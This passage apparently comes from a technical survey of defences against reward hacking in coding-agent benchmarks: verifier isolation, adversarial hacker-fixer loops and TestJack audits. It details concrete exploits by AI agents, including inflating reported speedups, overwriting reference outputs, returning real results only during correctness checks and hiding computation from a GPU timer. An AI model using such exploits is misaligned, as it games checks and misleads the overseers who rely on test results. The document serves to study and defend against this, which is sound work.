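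### Three layers in the training of Beam

The AI company Reflection used a simpler arrangement when it trained its model Beam to write software. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes three layers:

1. The harness takes only the patch from the agent's environment and grades it in a separate one.
2. Reflection removes later commits, and other files that might reveal the solution, from the agent's copy of the project.
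3. If the patch passes the tests, a language model examines the patch and the verifier for signs of reward hacking. A patch that it classifies as a successful hack gets no reward.

An agent that replaces the test runner on its own machine gains nothing, because the replacement isn't carried over to the clean environment where the patch is tested. A judge that sees only the patch and the verifier would not notice the replacement. If the agent copies the published fix, the patch works in any environment and looks like good code, so the best defence is to remove the fix before the agent starts. A patch that special-cases the tests also passes in a clean environment and doesn't need a leaked fix, but the judge can recognise it. None of these three defences would catch a fix that the model remembers from its training data.

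Separation doesn't make the patch harmless, because the verifier still runs it. When an agent has to rebuild a deleted feature, Reflection therefore also rejects unauthorised changes to the settings that select tests and to the hooks that control which code Python loads.

Reflection's first synthetic command-line tasks ran the verifier in the agent's own environment. The company found this generally too easy to exploit, so it separated the verifier from that environment. It also gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known reward hacks and discarded every command-line task that the agent could pass with an insufficient or incorrect solution. Discarding a task can't cause a correct solution to fail, as a faulty repair can, but it may leave the training set with too few of the tasks that are hardest to verify.

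Isolation itself can fail, as METR's August 2026 report on agents that left their test environment showed.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

A benchmark's developers usually want to keep their tasks, so they have to repair them, and doing this by hand is slow. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the work in June. Ziqian Zhong had also led the ImpossibleBench study. The method gives three roles to language models:

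1. The hacker has three attempts to earn the full reward without solving the task. It can read the verifier's source code.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the verifier to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. Otherwise the harness discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs, which helps when many tasks use the same test software.

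Reading the source code led to attacks that are hard to find otherwise. In a KernelBench task, the hacker, Gemini 3 Flash, exploited the fact that slowing the reference down also raises the reported speedup. It found the reference program in memory and made it do useless extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862. The reference outputs stayed correct. None of the 49 attempts without the source code used this trick.

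Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer, then tested the repaired verifiers against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows one KernelBench task, which uses the same verifier as the other 99 tasks at its level. The attackers had no hints and no access to the source, and an attack counted if it passed the check with a reported speedup of at least 12.

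| KernelBench verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro: attacks that worked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: honest solutions accepted | Opus 4.7: attacks that worked | Opus 4.7: honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% | 61% | 90% |
| Iteration 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, two checks relaxed | 61% | 98% | 2% | 92% |
| Final iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final iteration, two checks relaxed | 0% | 98% | 0% | 92% |

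The zeros in the second and fourth rows mean little, because a verifier that rejects everything also blocks every attack. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with KernelBench's reference program. Along with the exploits, the fixer blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code. The reference program never uses that function, so it kept passing while every legitimate kernel failed.

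The researchers then showed the fixer one honest solution that the verifier had wrongly rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. At iteration 5, the same relaxation let 61% of Gemini's attacks through again, but by the final iteration the other defences could stop the attacks without the two excessive checks. The final verifier also rejected all 133 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out published exploits, although 62% of those attempts had worked on the original verifier.

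On Terminal Bench, the loop included a real solver, and the results were more modest. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with published exploits as hints. The honest success rate fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, where the agent has to debug a logistic-regression program, the fixer added a comparison with reference gradients. The check stopped fake reports of success but also rejected honest programs that had improved the method by adding a penalty term.

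Some tasks have no good repair. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the traces visible from inside a container are the same if the agent only deletes the file.

### Attackers that can read the repaired verifier

The attackers in these tests never saw the repaired verifiers. The KernelBench researchers generated the attacks once and rescored them after each round. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised method more severely by giving some attackers the verifier's current source code.

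The revised method begins by separating the verifier from the agent. The harness runs the reference solution in a disposable container, notes which files it changes, and uses this to list the files that may be transferred to a fresh verifier container. The hacker and fixer then take turns as before, but the fixer can also shorten the list. A repair must pass a review, a replay of known honest solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that sees only the original instructions.

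GPT-5.6-Luna did the repairs for Terminal Bench and SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra did them for KernelBench. The table shows the success rates per attempt for one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Type of attempt | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | Attack without information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
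| | Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| | Attack with the verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| | Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | Attack without information | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Attack with the verifier's source | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| | Honest solution | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | Attack without information | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
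| | Attack with the verifier's source | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| | Honest solution | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |

Separating the verifier from the agent stopped most of the known Terminal Bench exploits, because these replace tools such as Python or the command shell on a machine the two share. It hardly affected attackers that could read the tests, because they could exploit gaps in the tests through the files they were supposed to submit. The repairs also worked against GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose attack success rates on Terminal Bench with access to the source fell from over 80% to 49% and 40%, respectively.

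These repairs by weaker models therefore hold up only partly against stronger ones. With the source and three attempts per task, Opus 5 still found an exploit in 72% of the repaired Terminal Bench tasks. The June method's perfect result on KernelBench is consistent with this, since its attackers did not have the source, and Opus 5 also scored zero without it.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the Terminal Bench repairs with parts of the method removed. When the hacker could not read the source during repair, later attacks by a hacker that could read it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% under the full method. With all three validations removed, the attack rate was 58%, but honest success dropped to 71%. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 recorded solutions when they were replayed, and its mistake was found only when a new honest solution needed a file missing from the transfer list.

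Repeated attack and repair also did better than a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance. After the single repair, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 83% of the time if the fixer had to pass the validations. If it did not, they succeeded 73% of the time, but honest success fell to 83%. The computation for the single repair cost about $25 in total, compared with $153 for the repeated process, so the larger budget may explain part of the difference.

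The tasks are not a random sample, because the researchers chose Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit. The two papers also give different figures for how common exploitable tasks are. Both describe an audit with the same 3,632 recorded hacks, but the June paper reports 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968, while the October paper reports 409 out of 1,860. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the June paper reports 13 out of 89 and the October paper reports 47. The whole difference lies in a group of collections that share tasks, so duplicates may have been handled differently.

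### Five repairs to one GPU task

One KernelBench task asks for a faster routine that averages a large array along one dimension. GPT-5.6-Terra attacked and repaired its verifier as follows:

1. The submission overwrote the stored reference outputs with zeros and returned zeros. The fixer cut the list of transferred files down to the solution alone.
2. The next submission read the stored outputs and returned them. The fixer ran the submission before the reference, as Baronio and colleagues had done.
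3. The submission changed the reference program, which then ran in its altered form. The fixer moved the reference to a protected location and ran the submission under an account with few rights.
4. The submission returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during the timing. The fixer checked the output of every timed run.
5. The submission computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer supplied a new input for every run.

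Three further attacks failed, and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5 later found another exploit by moving the calculation to the CPU. The timer measured only GPU work, so it recorded almost no time.

Write-protecting the reference outputs and the program that computes them would have prevented the attacks in steps 1 and 3. The other attacks left both unchanged. Each became the easiest remaining route only after the fixer had closed another.

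### New tests for submissions that have already passed

*TestJack*, from October 2026, strengthens a verifier by studying real submissions instead of deliberate attacks. For each patch that has passed, GPT-5.5 works through these steps:

1. It prepares one copy of the project with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with no patch. The unpatched copy shows which existing tests pass anyway and so say nothing about the patch.
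2. It lists the requirements in the task description and notes which ones the tests cover.
3. It looks for code that no test runs, for special-casing and for ordinary errors.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails.
5. A second agent reads the description and discards any test that demands something the description does not require.

A patch counts as wrong if any of these tests survives. In one task, an agent's program had to produce a smaller compressed file than before, and the official test compared only the lengths. The agent cut the end off the file, which made it smaller but unreadable. A test that decompresses the file exposes this.

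The audit lowered the success rate across five benchmarks from 50.6% to 33.2%. It rejected 7.6% of the passing runs on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long projects for which only 28 passing runs were available.

Auditing every run is expensive. A version that costs 85% less audits up to three runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the rest. On three benchmarks, it found 72% of the faulty runs that the full audit had found. A version that wrote its tests before seeing any submission, using only the task, the existing tests and the reference solution, found 13%, and SWE-ABS, an older method that also writes its tests in advance, found 10%. Many faults apparently depend on how a particular program works, so test authors rarely anticipate them.

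The cheaper version also rejected 64% of all passing runs, but the full audit had accepted half of the runs it rejected. *TestJack* attributes most of the disagreement to unclear instructions. For example, the instructions for one task don't make clear whether a file name may contain a colon. The reference solution allows it, so a test that requires it passes on the reference and fails many agents' patches, even if the agents' different reading of the instructions was reasonable. Running each new test on the reference solution would have prevented many simple mistakes in Rajan's repairs, but it can't detect this problem.

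The audited runs came from models up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5 found faults in the work of newer models. Because those runs finished before the new tests existed, the figures don't show how well the tests would work against an agent trained or selected on them.
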